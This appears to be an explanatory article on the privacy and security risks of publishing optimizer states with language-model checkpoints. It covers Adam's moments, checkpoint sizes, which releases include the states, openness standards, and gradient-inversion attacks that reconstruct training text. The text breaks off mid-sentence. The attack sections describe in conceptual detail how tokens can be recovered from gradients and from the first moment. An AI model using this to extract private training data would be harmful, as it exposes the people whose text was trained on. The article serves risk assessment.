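# Security and disclosure risks of releasing optimizer states with model checkpoints

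## What a training checkpoint holds besides the weights

A large language model is stored as a very long list of numbers called weights, or parameters. Training adjusts the weights until the model predicts text well. The program that adjusts them, called the optimizer, keeps its own set of numbers from one adjustment to the next, called the optimizer state. These are mainly running averages of how strongly recent data has pushed each weight up or down.

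Training takes weeks or months on hundreds of processors, some of which fail during the run. BigScience, the research collaboration that trained the 176-billion-parameter multilingual model BLOOM on 384 GPUs in 2022, lost one or two GPUs in an average week. According to the collaboration's paper, *BLOOM* (2022), the team saved a copy of the run, called a checkpoint, every three hours. A run can resume exactly where it stopped only if the checkpoint includes the optimizer state as well as the weights. Most developers who publish a finished model leave out the optimizer state and make a weights-only release, but a few have published the rest of the checkpoint too.

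Publishing the rest of a checkpoint might disclose passages from the training data or details of how the developer ran the training. It might also reduce the cost of training the model further, including for harmful purposes, and the files might endanger the people who load them. Both these risks and a laboratory's decision whether to withhold the files depend on what the files contain.

### Gradients, batches and steps

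At each position in a text, a language model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of one). The loss measures how poor the prediction was, and is lower when the model gave a higher probability to the token that actually came next. A weight's gradient is the rate at which the loss would change if that weight rose slightly. If the gradient is positive, raising the weight would make the predictions worse, so the optimizer lowers it; if the gradient is negative, the optimizer raises it.

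Computing the gradient over the whole dataset for every adjustment would be too slow, so training programs compute it on a sample of the text, called a batch. *GPT-NeoX-20B* (Black, Biderman and colleagues, 2022) describes a 20-billion-parameter model from the research group EleutherAI whose batches held 1,538 passages of 2,048 tokens each, about 3.15 million tokens. BLOOM's batches held 2,048 passages of the same length, or 4.2 million tokens. No single processor handles that much. *ZeRO* (Rajbhandari, Rasley and colleagues, 2019) describes the usual arrangement, in which each group of processors computes the gradient on an equal share of the batch and the groups then average their results. The optimizer therefore works only with the mean gradient over the whole batch, and each passage in a BLOOM batch supplied one of the 2,048 terms in that mean.

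One training step consists of drawing a batch, computing the average gradient over it and updating every weight. Training GPT-NeoX-20B took 150,000 steps. BLOOM took about 95,000, according to its model card (BigScience, 2022).

### Adam's update

The simplest optimizer subtracts a small multiple of the gradient from each weight. Large language models have mostly used something more elaborate, the Adam optimizer that Kingma and Ba (2014), in *Adam*, introduced, or its close variant AdamW. For each weight $\theta$, Adam keeps two numbers. The first moment, $m$, is a running average of recent gradients. The second moment, $v$, is a running average of recent squared gradients. Both start at zero. If $g_t$ is the batch gradient at step $t$, the optimizer updates them as follows:

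$$m_t = \beta_1 m_{t-1} + (1-\beta_1)\, g_t$$

$$v_t = \beta_2 v_{t-1} + (1-\beta_2)\, g_t^2$$

The two constants $\beta_1$ and $\beta_2$ lie between 0 and 1 and set how much of the old average survives each step. Kingma and Ba suggest 0.9 and 0.999. Because both averages start at zero, they come out too small early in the run. Adam corrects this by dividing each by the total weight it has built up so far:

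$$\hat m_t = \frac{m_t}{1-\beta_1^t}, \qquad \hat v_t = \frac{v_t}{1-\beta_2^t}$$

Then it changes the weight:

$$\theta_t = \theta_{t-1} - \alpha\, \frac{\hat m_t}{\sqrt{\hat v_t}+\epsilon}$$

Here $\alpha$ is the learning rate, which sets the size of the steps, and $\epsilon$ is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero.

The fraction compares the average gradient with the typical size of a gradient. If gradients from recent batches push a weight in the same direction, the fraction is close to 1 or −1 and the weight moves by roughly $\alpha$. If the gradients cancel out, the weight hardly moves. Multiplying every gradient by a thousand would not change the fraction, since the factor appears in both the numerator and the denominator. A quantity that rescales the gradient this way is called a preconditioner, and Adam computes its preconditioner from $v$.

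Take one weight that starts at 0.5, with $\alpha = 0.001$ and the other settings as Kingma and Ba suggest, and suppose that three successive batches give it gradients of 0.4, 0.2 and −0.3. At the first step $m$ is 0.1 × 0.4 = 0.04 and $v$ is 0.001 × 0.16 = 0.00016. The correction divides them by 0.1 and 0.001, which gives 0.4 and 0.16. The square root of 0.16 is 0.4, so the fraction is 1 and the weight drops by 0.001. (The first step has this size for any gradient that is not vanishingly small.) The other two steps follow the same recipe:

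| Step | Gradient | m | v | Corrected m | Root of corrected v | Change | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.4 | 0.0400 | 0.000160 | 0.4000 | 0.4000 | −0.001000 | 0.499000 |
| 2 | 0.2 | 0.0560 | 0.000200 | 0.2947 | 0.3162 | −0.000932 | 0.498068 |
| 3 | −0.3 | 0.0204 | 0.000290 | 0.0753 | 0.3109 | −0.000242 | 0.497826 |

The third gradient is negative and would have raised the weight on its own, but the weight still falls because $m$ includes the two earlier positive gradients. A checkpoint saved after this step would contain $m = 0.0204$, $v = 0.00029$ and the step number 3, but none of the three gradients. Many other sets of three gradients would have produced the same $m$, and $v$ would be the same if the last gradient had been +0.3, since squaring removes the sign.

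AdamW also shrinks every weight by a small fraction at each step, but it does this separately, so the two averages, $m$ and $v$, reflect only the loss. BLOOM's developers used gradient clipping, which scales down unusually large gradients before they enter the averages. Li, Dangel and colleagues (2025) point out in *Fishers for Free?* that $v$ holds the square of a batch's average gradient, not the average of its examples' squared gradients. A passage that produces a large gradient for a weight can therefore leave little trace in $v$ if gradients from the rest of the batch cancel it. They still find $v$ usable as a rough estimate of the Fisher diagonal, a measure of how strongly the model's predictions depend on each parameter.

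### How fast the averages fade

Substituting each update into the next turns $m_t$ into a weighted sum of all past gradients. The newest gradient has weight $1-\beta_1$, and a gradient $k$ steps old has weight

$$(1-\beta_1)\,\beta_1^k$$

The same holds for squared gradients in $v$, with $\beta_2$. Such an average reaches back roughly $1/(1-\beta)$ steps. Gradients within that window carry a little under two thirds of the total weight, and older gradients carry the rest, each counting less the older it is.

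| β | Weight of the newest gradient | Effective window (steps) | Steps until a gradient's weight halves | Steps that carry 99% of the weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 10% | 10 | 7 | 44 |
| 0.95 | 5% | 20 | 14 | 90 |
| 0.999 | 0.1% | 1,000 | 693 | about 4,600 |

Li and colleagues mistakenly give a time constant of about 10,000 steps for 0.999. They define the time constant as the number of steps needed to reach 63% of the total weight, which gives 1,000. *A Rod Flow Model for Adam at the Edge of Stability* (2026) also gives a figure on the order of 1,000 steps for $v$ to settle.

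Developers of large models often depart from the default decay rate of 0.999 for $v$, which greatly changes how much of the run it reflects. GPT-NeoX-20B and BLOOM both used 0.9 for $m$ and 0.95 for $v$. In BLOOM's final state, $m$ therefore mostly reflects the last 10 batches (about 42 million tokens) and $v$ the last 20 (about 84 million), from a run that processed 366 billion tokens. Those 20 steps took roughly the last half hour of three and a half months of training. With 0.999, the window for $v$ would have covered about 4.2 billion tokens, a little over 1% of the run.

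A gradient's contribution to $m$ shrinks with every step and, although it never reaches zero in the formula, it eventually becomes too small to register in the saved file. At $\beta_1 = 0.9$, the contribution of a gradient of ordinary size falls below the rounding error of a 32-bit number after about 150 steps.

### What other optimizers store

Adam is no longer the only choice for large runs. Muon, a newer optimizer, treats each weight matrix in the model's hidden layers as a single object and keeps one momentum matrix for it. In the version that *Muon Learns More Robust and Transferable Features than Adam* (2026) presents, the rule for this matrix is the same as Adam's rule for $m$:

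$$M_t = \beta M_{t-1} + (1-\beta)\, G_t$$

where $G_t$ is the matrix of gradients. Before applying an update, Muon evens out the matrix so that it keeps its directions and discards their relative strengths. That operation affects only the update. The average that carries over to the next step, and so into the checkpoint, still has the strengths in it.

Muon has no counterpart to $v$, which halves the optimizer state for the matrices it trains (*Can Muon Fine-tune Adam-Pretrained Models?*, 2026). A checkpoint from a Muon run still contains some of Adam's moments, because in the standard setup that *MeqMuon* (2026) describes, AdamW trains the output layer, the one-dimensional parameters and the embedding table, which has a row for every token in the vocabulary.

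Shampoo stores more than Adam does. For a weight matrix with $a$ rows and $b$ columns, it keeps an $a \times a$ matrix that accumulates $G_t G_t^\top$ and a $b \times b$ matrix that accumulates $G_t^\top G_t$. These matrices record which rows, and which columns, tend to have related gradients, while Adam's $v$ holds only a separate number for each weight. The original Shampoo sums these products without decay, so the contributions of early batches never shrink, although later implementations often use a running average. SOAP runs Adam in a rotated coordinate system derived from Shampoo's matrices, so its state includes both those matrices and a pair of moments. Because the contents of the optimizer state depend on the optimizer, a finding about Adam's moments may not apply to a release that used Shampoo.

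### The rest of a training state

A full training state has to restore the whole run, so it includes more than the optimizer's averages. NVIDIA's *Checkpointing in NeMo AutoModel*, the manual for one of the company's training libraries, shows an example directory with one folder for the model, another for the optimizer, and separate files for the step scheduler, the random-number generators and the data loader. The directory also contains the run's configuration and its recorded losses.

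The step counter is a single number, but Adam needs it to compute the correction terms above, and the training program needs it to set the learning rate $\alpha$, which follows a schedule over the run. BLOOM's learning rate rose over the first 375 million tokens and then declined along a cosine curve planned to last 410 billion. The team stopped training at 366 billion, before the rate reached its intended minimum.

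Random-number state lets a resumed run make the same random choices the interrupted run would have made. The data loader's file records how far each group of processors had got through the dataset, so that the resumed run neither repeats nor skips passages. Someone who has the same dataset in the same order can use this file to find particular text, but on its own it reveals little more than how far the run had got.

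These items take up almost no space and are easy to separate from the weights. NVIDIA's library writes the optimizer to its own folder in its own file format, and the manual recommends waiting until the final checkpoint to export the weights in a form that other tools can load. The ordinary export from a library like this contains only the weights, so a developer would have to decide separately to publish the optimizer state.

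### Counting the bytes

Most of a training state's size comes from four numbers per parameter. The first is the weight in a 16-bit format such as bf16, which takes two bytes. Modern training does most of its arithmetic in such formats, and developers usually publish weights in them. The optimizer works on a more precise copy of each weight, the master weight, which takes four bytes. In the standard arrangement, $m$ and $v$ also take four bytes each. The total is 2 + 4 + 4 + 4 = 14 bytes per parameter, seven times the size of the 16-bit weights alone.

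Engineers often quote 16 bytes per parameter instead. Rajbhandari and colleagues give this figure, and *Placement Semantics for Distributed Deep Learning* (2026) still uses it. It describes memory during training, which includes a two-byte gradient for each parameter. A checkpoint doesn't need to include the gradient. Both papers also count the master weights as part of the optimizer state, which affects comparisons of published sizes.

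Published sizes for two models show how much larger a full training checkpoint is than the weights alone. Ecosyste.ms' *GPT-NeoX*, which reproduces EleutherAI's documentation, lists GPT-NeoX-20B at 39 GB without optimizer states and 268 GB with them. The model card, EleutherAI's *GPT-NeoX-20B*, gives the exact parameter count. For BLOOM, Hugging Face's *The Technology Behind BLOOM Training* reports 329 GB for the bf16 weights and 2.3 TB for a checkpoint with bf16 and fp32 weights and fp32 optimizer states.

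| Model | Parameters | 2 bytes each | Listed, weights only | 14 bytes each | Listed, full |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-NeoX-20B | 20,554,567,680 | 38.3 GiB | 39 GB | 268.0 GiB | 268 GB |
| BLOOM | 176,247,271,424 | 328.3 GiB | 329 GB | 2.24 TiB | 2.3 TB |

The listed sizes seem to be in binary units (a GiB is about 7% larger than a GB), in which case the figures agree. Real directories can be somewhat larger than the formula gives. BigScience's public repository *bloom-optimizer-states*, for example, occupies 2.51 TB, or about 14.2 bytes per parameter.

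Fourteen bytes per parameter is a convention, and newer recipes often save less, so a file's size is a reasonable but inconclusive guide to its contents. *M+Adam* (2026), for example, lists a version of AdamW that keeps $m$ and $v$ in bf16, which takes eight bytes per parameter with 32-bit master weights and six without them.

A training state also contains the master weights, a more precise copy of the model than the published one. *Large-Scale Deep Learning Optimizations* (2021), a survey, explains that this copy is kept because updates much smaller than the weight itself would otherwise be lost. In the worked example, the three weights in the table (0.499000, 0.498068 and 0.497826) all round to 0.498047, because neighbouring bf16 values just below 0.5 lie about 0.002 apart. Someone with only the 16-bit file could not tell that the second and third steps had taken place. The effect is stronger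 at the small learning rates that large models use. For a weight near 0.01, bf16 values lie about 0.00006 apart, which is ten times the typical limit on a single Adam step at the lowest learning rate in BLOOM's schedule. Anyone with the master weights can round them to get the published weights, but nobody can reverse the rounding.

### Three kinds of recipient

How much a person can learn or do with these files depends on which of them that person has.

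Someone with only the weights has the 16-bit model and whatever the developer wrote about it, and can already do a lot with them. EleutherAI describes its 39 GB download of GPT-NeoX-20B as suitable for both running the model and fine-tuning it (training it further on new data). A person who fine-tunes from this file starts $m$ and $v$ at zero, just as the original run did at its first step. Optimizer states pose a risk of their own only if they let someone do something this person can't.

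Besides the model weights, a single training state contains the master weights, the two moments at that step and the step counter. It may also contain the data loader's position. A person who downloads BigScience's repository of BLOOM's state at step 95,000 gets the optimizer's part of this. The moments give a blurred view of the last few dozen batches and almost no information about the months of training before them.

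Someone with a series of training states from the same run has several such views, and the spacing between them makes a great difference. If two states come from consecutive steps, a line of arithmetic recovers the batch gradient between them:

$$g_t = \frac{m_t - \beta_1 m_{t-1}}{1-\beta_1}$$

In the worked example, this gives (0.0204 − 0.9 × 0.056) / 0.1 = −0.3, which is the third gradient with the correct sign. Real checkpoints are much further apart. BLOOM was saved every three hours, or roughly every 100 steps. Over that interval, the earlier $m$ decays to less than a ten-thousandth of its value, so each state is effectively a separate sample of the run. The intermediate versions of BLOOM that BigScience published are 5,000 steps apart, and EleutherAI saved GPT-NeoX-20B every 1,000 steps. Weights-only checkpoints do not count as a series in this sense, however many there are, because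 they contain no moments. A dense series is most likely to be found in the developer's own storage. NVIDIA's library keeps every intermediate checkpoint unless the user sets a limit, so an insider or intruder could obtain far more than any public release has offered.

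## Who publishes optimizer states, and what openness standards ask

Several research groups have published optimizer states for anyone to download. Most of these groups also published their training code, and some published the training data. Two standards for open AI mention optimizer state by name. The Open Source AI Definition gives it as an example of something a developer might release. A sentence in the Model Openness Framework, read literally, makes releasing it compulsory.

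### Releases that include optimizer states

EleutherAI offered GPT-NeoX-20B as two downloads, which its documentation, reproduced by Ecosyste.ms, calls "slim weights" and "full weights". The name "full weights" is a little misleading, since Adam's two moments account for two thirds of the larger download's extra bytes.

BigScience published the optimizer state of the 176-billion-parameter BLOOM in a separate repository, which contains the state from a single training step. Its *bloom-7b1-optimizer-states* repository, for the roughly 7-billion-parameter BLOOM-7B1, contains states from two steps, 325,750 and 337,500. These steps are much too far apart for anyone to recover a batch gradient by subtracting the earlier first moment from the later one.

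Pythia-1B belongs to a family of models built for studying how language models change during training. EleutherAI's *Pythia-1B GPT-NeoX Checkpoints* offers the raw files from its training run, with one branch for each saved step, and lists the Adam optimizer's moments among the contents. It directs people who only want to run the model to a separate weights-only repository.

The Allen Institute for AI (AI2), a nonprofit laboratory, released its first OLMo models in February 2024. According to AI2's instructions from that year, each checkpoint directory contained a configuration file, the weights (`model.pt`), the optimizer state (`optim.pt`) and the rest of the training state (`train.pt`). A user could resume training from a checkpoint, such as step 1,000 of the one-billion-parameter run, by giving the training program the checkpoint's web address. AI2 also published the order in which it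 fed training data to the models, along with a short program that prints every token in a chosen batch.

*Accelerating the Science of Language Models* (Groeneveld, Beltagy and colleagues, 2024), the paper that introduced these models, however, lists the final weights, more than 500 intermediate checkpoints, the training logs and the data, but not the optimizer states. Someone who relied on the paper would have concluded that AI2 had withheld them.

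*SwaFlow* (Oba, Mizuki and colleagues, 2026) released the newest series in November 2026, with 386 full training states from a family of models with between 150 million and 3 billion parameters. Some of the models predict the next token, and the others learn to recover text from noise. The states are usually 40 billion tokens apart, or about 4,800 steps. Each includes the optimizer state and the data loader's position but not the random-number state behind the noise, so a resumed run draws different noise from the original. At 14 bytes per parameter, all 386 would take a little under 7 TB, less than three times the size of BLOOM's single state. Storage is therefore not much of an obstacle to publishing a whole series for small models.

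### Releases that mention only checkpoints

Developers use "checkpoint" for both a full training state and a bare set of weights, so many releases are hard to classify from their descriptions. In *OLMo*, the later version of the project's instructions, AI2 offers checkpoints of the OLMo 2 models at least every 1,000 steps, in its own format and in the format that Hugging Face's software reads, but doesn't mention optimizer states. AI2's newer training library, OLMo-core, has a function that saves the weights and optimizer state together, so the files in AI2's own format may well contain both, though the function doesn't show what AI2 uploaded.

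Two other releases also leave it unclear whether optimizer states are included. *Apertus 1.5* (2026) describes a Swiss family of models whose final versions users can download only after accepting an acceptable-use policy. The same repositories contain major intermediate checkpoints. The *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026) describes a 16-billion-parameter model trained on AMD processors and promises its "complete" model flow, with checkpoints from every major stage of training. Elsewhere it calls these files "stage-by-stage model weights", which suggests but doesn't confirm that the optimizer states are missing.

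| Release | Optimizer state | Published states or checkpoints |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-NeoX-20B | Included in the larger download | One full download |
| BLOOM (176B) | Included, in a separate repository | One, at step 95,000 |
| BLOOM-7B1 | Included, in a separate repository | Two, 11,750 steps apart |
| Pythia-1B | Included, in a separate repository | A series, one branch per saved step |
| OLMo 1B and 7B (2024) | Included, as a separate file | A series |
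| SwaFlow | Included | 386, mostly 40 billion tokens apart |
| OLMo 2 | Not mentioned in the instructions | At least every 1,000 steps |
| Apertus 1.5 | Not mentioned in the release summary | Major intermediate checkpoints |
| Instella-MoE | Not mentioned; the summary refers to weights | Every major training stage |

"Not mentioned" in this table does not mean "withheld". The OLMo paper didn't mention optimizer states either, and AI2 had published them.

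### What researchers gain

Black and colleagues hoped that freely available checkpoints of GPT-NeoX-20B would help people study how language models develop during training, and that this would benefit work on safety and interpretability (the study of how models work internally). Much of that research needs only the weights. For instance, Oba and colleagues tracked the geometry of their models' embedding tables during training and measured the loss on unseen text, neither of which requires Adam's moments.

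The optimizer state matters when a researcher wants to resume training from the middle of a run. Oba and colleagues did this to test a change in the training data. Their noise-based models had been trained only on sequences in which every token was noisy, and they handled clean prompts badly. The team trained a branch from the state at 1.9 trillion tokens to 2 trillion, leaving the beginning of some sequences clean, and continued the original run unchanged as the control. The branch learned to use a clean prompt, and its loss on the original task rose by about 1%. The team could attribute the difference to the clean beginnings because both runs started from the same weights and optimizer state and used the same data order. If the branch had restarted Adam from zero, that would have been a second difference between the runs.

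Full states also allow outsiders to check part of a training run. With a state, the training code and the order of the data, a researcher could retrain a model from one published checkpoint to the next and compare the result with the published version. The match would not be exact. Oba and colleagues warn that different hardware will not reproduce a run bit for bit, and their own states lack some of the random-number state.

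OLMo and SwaFlow are also useful for studying disclosure, because researchers who try to reconstruct training text from the moments could check their results against the actual data. Both projects trained with a $\beta_2$ of 0.95, so the second moment mostly reflects the last 20 batches, about 84 million tokens for OLMo and 168 million for SwaFlow. Anyone can look up what those batches contained. Oba and colleagues traced 170 sequences from eight points in training back to their source documents, and the documents produced exactly the tokens used in training.

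### Why developers leave them out

Developers say less about why they leave out optimizer states. For large models, the most likely reason is size, since a single full state for a trillion-parameter model would take about 14 TB. Demand also seems low, because most users want to run or fine-tune a model, and the weights are enough for both. BigScience's optimizer-state repository for the large BLOOM model had eight likes on Hugging Face, and the one for BLOOM-7B1 had none, though people can download files without liking a repository.

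Oba and colleagues describe in detail what they held back. They saved an optimizer state every 20 billion tokens but released only every other one for most of the run. Beyond 2 trillion tokens, they released the 3-billion-parameter model's states only every 500 billion tokens. They don't mention privacy or misuse in this description.

Groeneveld and colleagues consider the risks of releasing the model and its data as a whole. They acknowledge that the training data probably contains personal information and that people may use the models in harmful ways. They argue that openness will also speed up research on preventing those harms, and that a stricter licence would achieve little because comparable models were already available on permissive terms. This last argument doesn't apply to optimizer states, because far fewer developers had published them.

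Another possible reason privacy did not come up is that GPT-NeoX-20B, OLMo and SwaFlow were all trained on public datasets, so anybody could already read a passage recovered from their optimizer states. These releases are a poor guide for a company that trained on customers' messages or licensed books.

### The missing OLMo-7B files

AI2's optimizer states for OLMo-7B accidentally disappeared from public view for a time. In *Optimizer and trainer states for OLMo-7B (Feb. 2024)*, posted on GitHub on 13 February 2025, rahuln (2025) asked AI2 where to find them in order to continue pretraining from intermediate points in the original run, starting with the saved optimizer state. An older version of the instructions still listed the addresses, but the files were gone.

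Two days later, a member of AI2's GitHub organisation replied that the files "were deleted by mistake" and were being restored. When rahuln asked again on 28 February, the staff member estimated that the upload would take another three or four days and offered to upload any particular checkpoint first. The first five were back on 2 March. The public list began at step 5,000, so rahuln asked for the earlier ones, and on 4 March the staff member promised them by the end of the week.

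This case does not suggest that AI2 had second thoughts about publishing optimizer states. Its staff treated the files as ordinary research material and offered to make them available sooner when a stranger asked. The user either alerted AI2 to the missing files or asked about them while AI2 was still restoring them, which also fits the impression that few people use these files. Deleting the files could not have removed copies that others had already downloaded.

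### Uploads that nobody may have planned

Developers can also publish optimizer states without deciding to. Training programs commonly save the optimizer's files in the same directory as the weights, so uploading the whole directory publishes both.

The Hugging Face repository *pythia-1b-sft-hh*, by the user yongzx, looks like an example. It contains a fine-tuned version of Pythia-1B and a 1.73 GB optimizer state, uploaded with the message "upload checkpoint checkpoint_14000 main". Judging by its name, the file holds one processor's share of the state. A complete set of master weights and moments for a model of this size would take about 12 GB. It is unknown whether yongzx meant to publish the file, and one case doesn't show how common such uploads are.

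Accidental uploads of optimizer states could matter more after fine-tuning than after pretraining, because fine-tuning datasets are much smaller. One pass over 10,000 examples in batches of 32 takes 313 steps. With Adam's default β2 of 0.999, the second moment averages squared gradients over about the last 1,000 steps, so it would reflect the entire dataset. BLOOM's final second moment mostly reflects a tiny fraction of its training data. People also fine-tune models on material they would never publish, such as internal documents or medical notes.

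### The Open Source AI Definition

The Open Source Initiative, which maintains the standard definition of open-source software, has also written an Open Source AI Definition. Version 1.0 requires a developer to provide whatever a skilled person would want in order to modify the system. This covers the complete code, detailed information about the training data, and the parameters, which the definition calls "weights or other configuration settings".

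The definition mentions optimizer state only in an example under its requirement for parameters, which "might include" checkpoints from key intermediate stages "as well as the final optimizer state". The word "might" seems deliberate, because the matching example for code lists what a release "must include". A developer can therefore satisfy the parameters requirement by publishing the weights without the optimizer state.

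The Open Source Initiative's definition doesn't require the best form for every kind of modification, and people routinely modify models from the weights alone. One could still argue for a stricter reading if the aim is to provide the best form for making modifications, since a developer who continues pretraining would want the optimizer state, as rahuln did. The definition is voluntary and has no legal force of its own, but a developer who falls short of it loses the Initiative's support for calling the model open source.

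### The Model Openness Framework

The Model Openness Framework (White, Osborne and colleagues, 2024) is a voluntary scheme for grading published models. LF AI & Data, a branch of the Linux Foundation, made it a formal standard in December 2024. Class III, the lowest of its three classes, covers the model and basic documentation. Class II adds code and evaluation data, and Class I adds the training data and intermediate checkpoints. To qualify for a class, a developer must supply every component it requires.

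LF AI & Data's *The Model Openness Framework (MOF) Specification* (2024) uses "MUST" and "SHOULD" in the sense taken from internet standards. "MUST" marks an absolute requirement, while "SHOULD" marks a recommendation that a developer may set aside for a good reason. The rule on final parameters, which applies to all three classes, uses both words about the optimizer state. It first states that key intermediate checkpoints and "the final optimizer state SHOULD be included". The next sentence sets a minimum, under which a developer "MUST" distribute the final parameters and, "when applicable", the optimizer state.

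On a literal reading, the second sentence prevails, and a weights-only release fails to qualify even for Class III. The rule's title supports this reading, since White and colleagues called the component "Final Checkpoints" and the specification renamed it "Checkpoints and Optimizer State". Yet White and colleagues present Class III as an entry point containing the architecture, the "final weights and biases" and documentation, with no optimizer state. Excluding nearly every model that people call open would conflict with that purpose, so the drafters probably did not intend the strict result, even though their text requires it.

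The phrase "when applicable" could exempt some models, although the specification doesn't define it. AI2 made the final OLMo 2 7B by averaging the weights of three separately trained models, and Oba and colleagues made their final model by averaging the weights of many saved states. Averaging doesn't use an optimizer, so these final models have no optimizer state to publish. It would be a stretch to apply the phrase to a developer who has the optimizer state on disk but prefers not to release it.

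Under the specification, optimizer states from key intermediate stages "MUST be included" for Class I, again when applicable. Few releases meet this condition, and publishing the states isn't enough on its own. BLOOM's final optimizer state is public, but White and colleagues don't count the model as open because its licence forbids certain uses. SwaFlow's training states, released under the permissive Apache 2.0 licence, come much closer to meeting the Class I requirements.

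Both standards make allowances for private training data. The Open Source AI Definition lets a developer describe data that it cannot share, and Class III of the Model Openness Framework requires only a summary of the dataset. LF AI & Data also asks developers to document any limits on sharing datasets "due to privacy or sensitivity", but its rules on optimizer states have no such provision. A hospital could therefore keep its patients' records confidential and still be expected to publish running averages of the gradients those records produced. The weights, which both standards require, also come from the records and would pose a similar problem. Publishing the optimizer state as well would add to the risk only if someone could use it to learn more about the records than the weights alone reveal.

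## Recovering training examples from the moment buffers

The most serious disclosure an optimizer state could cause is of the training text. Adam's first moment, $m$, is an average of gradients, and researchers have known for several years how to reconstruct a training example from its gradient, a technique called gradient inversion. Nearly all of this work concerns federated learning, in which hospitals, phones or other clients train a shared model on private data and send a central server their gradients instead of the data. The attacker is usually the server, which follows the training protocol but tries to reconstruct the clients' data.

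There appears to be no published attack that takes a saved optimizer state as input. Any estimate of the risk therefore depends on attacks on gradients and on how much information about a gradient remains in $m$.

### Rebuilding an input from its gradient

Geiping, Bauermeister and colleagues (2020), in *Inverting Gradients*, worked with images. Their attacker has the model's weights and the gradient that a private image produced, and proceeds as follows:

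1. Start with a random image as a guess.
2. Compute the gradient that the guess would produce at the same weights.
3. Measure how far its direction differs from that of the observed gradient.
4. Adjust the pixels slightly to reduce the difference, then return to step 2.

If $g$ is the observed gradient and $x$ is the guess, the attack minimises

$$1 - \frac{\langle \nabla_\theta L(x),\, g\rangle}{\|\nabla_\theta L(x)\|\,\|g\|} + \lambda\,\mathrm{TV}(x)$$

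The fraction equals 1 when the two gradients point the same way, whatever their lengths. Geiping and colleagues ignore length because it mostly reflects how well the model already handles the example. Gradient clipping changes only the length, so it would not hinder this attack. The last term penalises speckled images, which are unlikely to be photographs.

For some layers, the inputs can be calculated exactly from the gradients, without guessing. A neuron in a fully connected layer multiplies its inputs by weights and adds a constant called the bias. The gradient for each weight is the neuron's error signal times the matching input, and the gradient for the bias is the error signal alone. If the inputs are 2 and 5 and the error signal is 0.3, the weight gradients are 0.6 and 1.5, and dividing both by the bias gradient of 0.3 returns 2 and 5.

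Recovering examples from a batch is harder because their gradients are added together. *Uncovering Privacy Vulnerabilities through Analytical Gradient Inversion Attacks* (Eltaras, Malluhi and colleagues, 2025) reports that the first guess-and-adjust attack worked on batches of up to eight images. Geiping and colleagues recovered several recognisable images from a batch of 100.

Wang, Lee and Lei (2023), in *Reconstructing Training Data from Model Gradient, Provably*, proved that a single gradient can identify every example in a batch for certain fully connected networks, even untrained ones. Identification requires the batch to contain no more unknown numbers than the model has parameters. Meeting this condition doesn't make the search practical, because the general problem is NP-complete even for one example, so no known method solves every case efficiently.

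### Recovering text exactly

An attacker can adjust a guessed pixel in small steps but not a guessed token, because each token is one of tens of thousands of separate options. *Uncovering Gradient Inversion Risks in Practical Language Model Training* (2025) reports that the first attacks on text reused the methods for images and depended heavily on the starting guess. *DAGER* (2024), by Petrov and colleagues, instead exploited the fact that the vocabulary is finite.

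A language model represents each token as a vector of $d$ numbers, where $d$ is the model's hidden width. The first attention layer multiplies these vectors by a weight matrix. If the rows of $X$ are the vectors for all the tokens in the batch, and $D$ contains the error signals, then the gradient for that matrix is

$$G = X^\top D$$

Every column of $G$ is thus a weighted sum of the batch's token vectors. With two tokens and a width of three, all the columns would lie in a single plane, which would also contain the vectors of those two tokens but almost no others. The same holds in higher dimensions as long as the batch has fewer tokens than $d$. The attacker can therefore test every token in the vocabulary and keep the ones whose vectors lie in the span of $G$'s columns.

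This span test yields a list of tokens. To put them in order, the attack repeats the test on the second layer, where a token's vector also depends on the tokens before it. It extends each candidate sentence one token at a time and drops any candidate that fails, without ever having to match a full gradient.

Petrov and colleagues measured success with ROUGE-1, the overlap in single words between the recovered and original text. On short film reviews, the scores were:

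| Sentences in the batch | GPT-2 (width 768) | LLaMA-2 7B (width 4,096) |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 100.0% | 100.0% |
| 32 | 98.0% | 100.0% |
| 64 | 2.8% | 97.9% |
| 128 | 0.0% | 99.7% |

GPT-2's score drops sharply once the number of tokens approaches the model's width. LLaMA-2 is wider, so the attack can recover larger batches from it. A bigger model is therefore more exposed to this attack at the same batch size.

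Later attacks deal better with mixed or imprecise gradients. *SOMP* (Li and Li, 2026) builds a pool of likely tokens, assembles candidate sentences from it, and then looks for a small set of sentences whose gradients add up to the observed one. On GPT-2, GPT-J-6B and Qwen3-8B, it outperformed *DAGER* on long texts in batches of 16 and still recovered meaningful fragments from batches of 128. *TIGER* (Kalikman, Petrov and colleagues, 2026) replaces the yes-or-no span test with a distance that the attacker gradually reduces. It tolerates low-precision gradients and some added noise, both of which can defeat the original test.

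### Updates that span several steps

Clients often take many training steps before they report back, and the server then sees only the weights at the start and at the end. Dimitrov, Balunović and colleagues (2022) explain in *Data Leakage in Federated Averaging* that this is harder to attack because the client computes its later gradients at intermediate weights the server never sees, and the server doesn't know which examples went into which batch. Their attack simulates the client's training session on guessed images and adjusts the guesses until the session ends at the observed weights. On handwritten characters, it recovered more than 45% of a client's images after ten passes over ten batches of five, while an earlier method recovered less than 10%.

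*NL-SME* (Xia, Yu and colleagues, 2025) avoids the simulation by approximating the whole update with gradients at just two sets of weights. It assumes that the attacker knows the images' labels and that the client uses plain gradient descent, without momentum.

The span test also works across several steps, because the columns of a gradient matrix summed over ten batches are still weighted sums of token vectors, but with more tokens. When a client trained GPT-2 on 16 sentences for ten passes, in batches of four, *DAGER* reached a ROUGE-1 of 95.4%.

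These results come from plain gradient descent, where the total change in the weights is proportional to the sum of the gradients. This doesn't hold for Adam, which divides each entry of $m$ by a different number before updating the weights. Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out in *From Efficiency to Leakage Privacy Backdoor in Federated Language Model Fine-Tuning* that reversing Adam's updates requires its intermediate states, which clients in federated learning don't send. A published training state, however, contains one of these intermediate states.

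### From a gradient to the first moment

Adam does its dividing after the averaging, so $m$ itself is still a plain weighted sum of gradients. For the attention matrix above,

$$m_t = (1-\beta_1)\sum_{k\ge 0} \beta_1^{k}\, X_{t-k}^\top D_{t-k}$$

The columns of $m$ are therefore weighted sums of the token vectors from all the batches that contributed to it, though only approximately, because the vectors shift a little during training. The change between two weights-only checkpoints from an Adam run lacks this structure, which is the best reason to think that an optimizer state could disclose text that the weights don't. Muon's momentum matrix would also have this structure, since it follows the same rule as $m$. Adam's second moment, $v$, would not, because squaring the entries destroys their signs and the structure.

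In two situations an attacker can go further and extract one batch's exact gradient. The simpler one is a state saved after the first step of a run. Both moments start at zero, so

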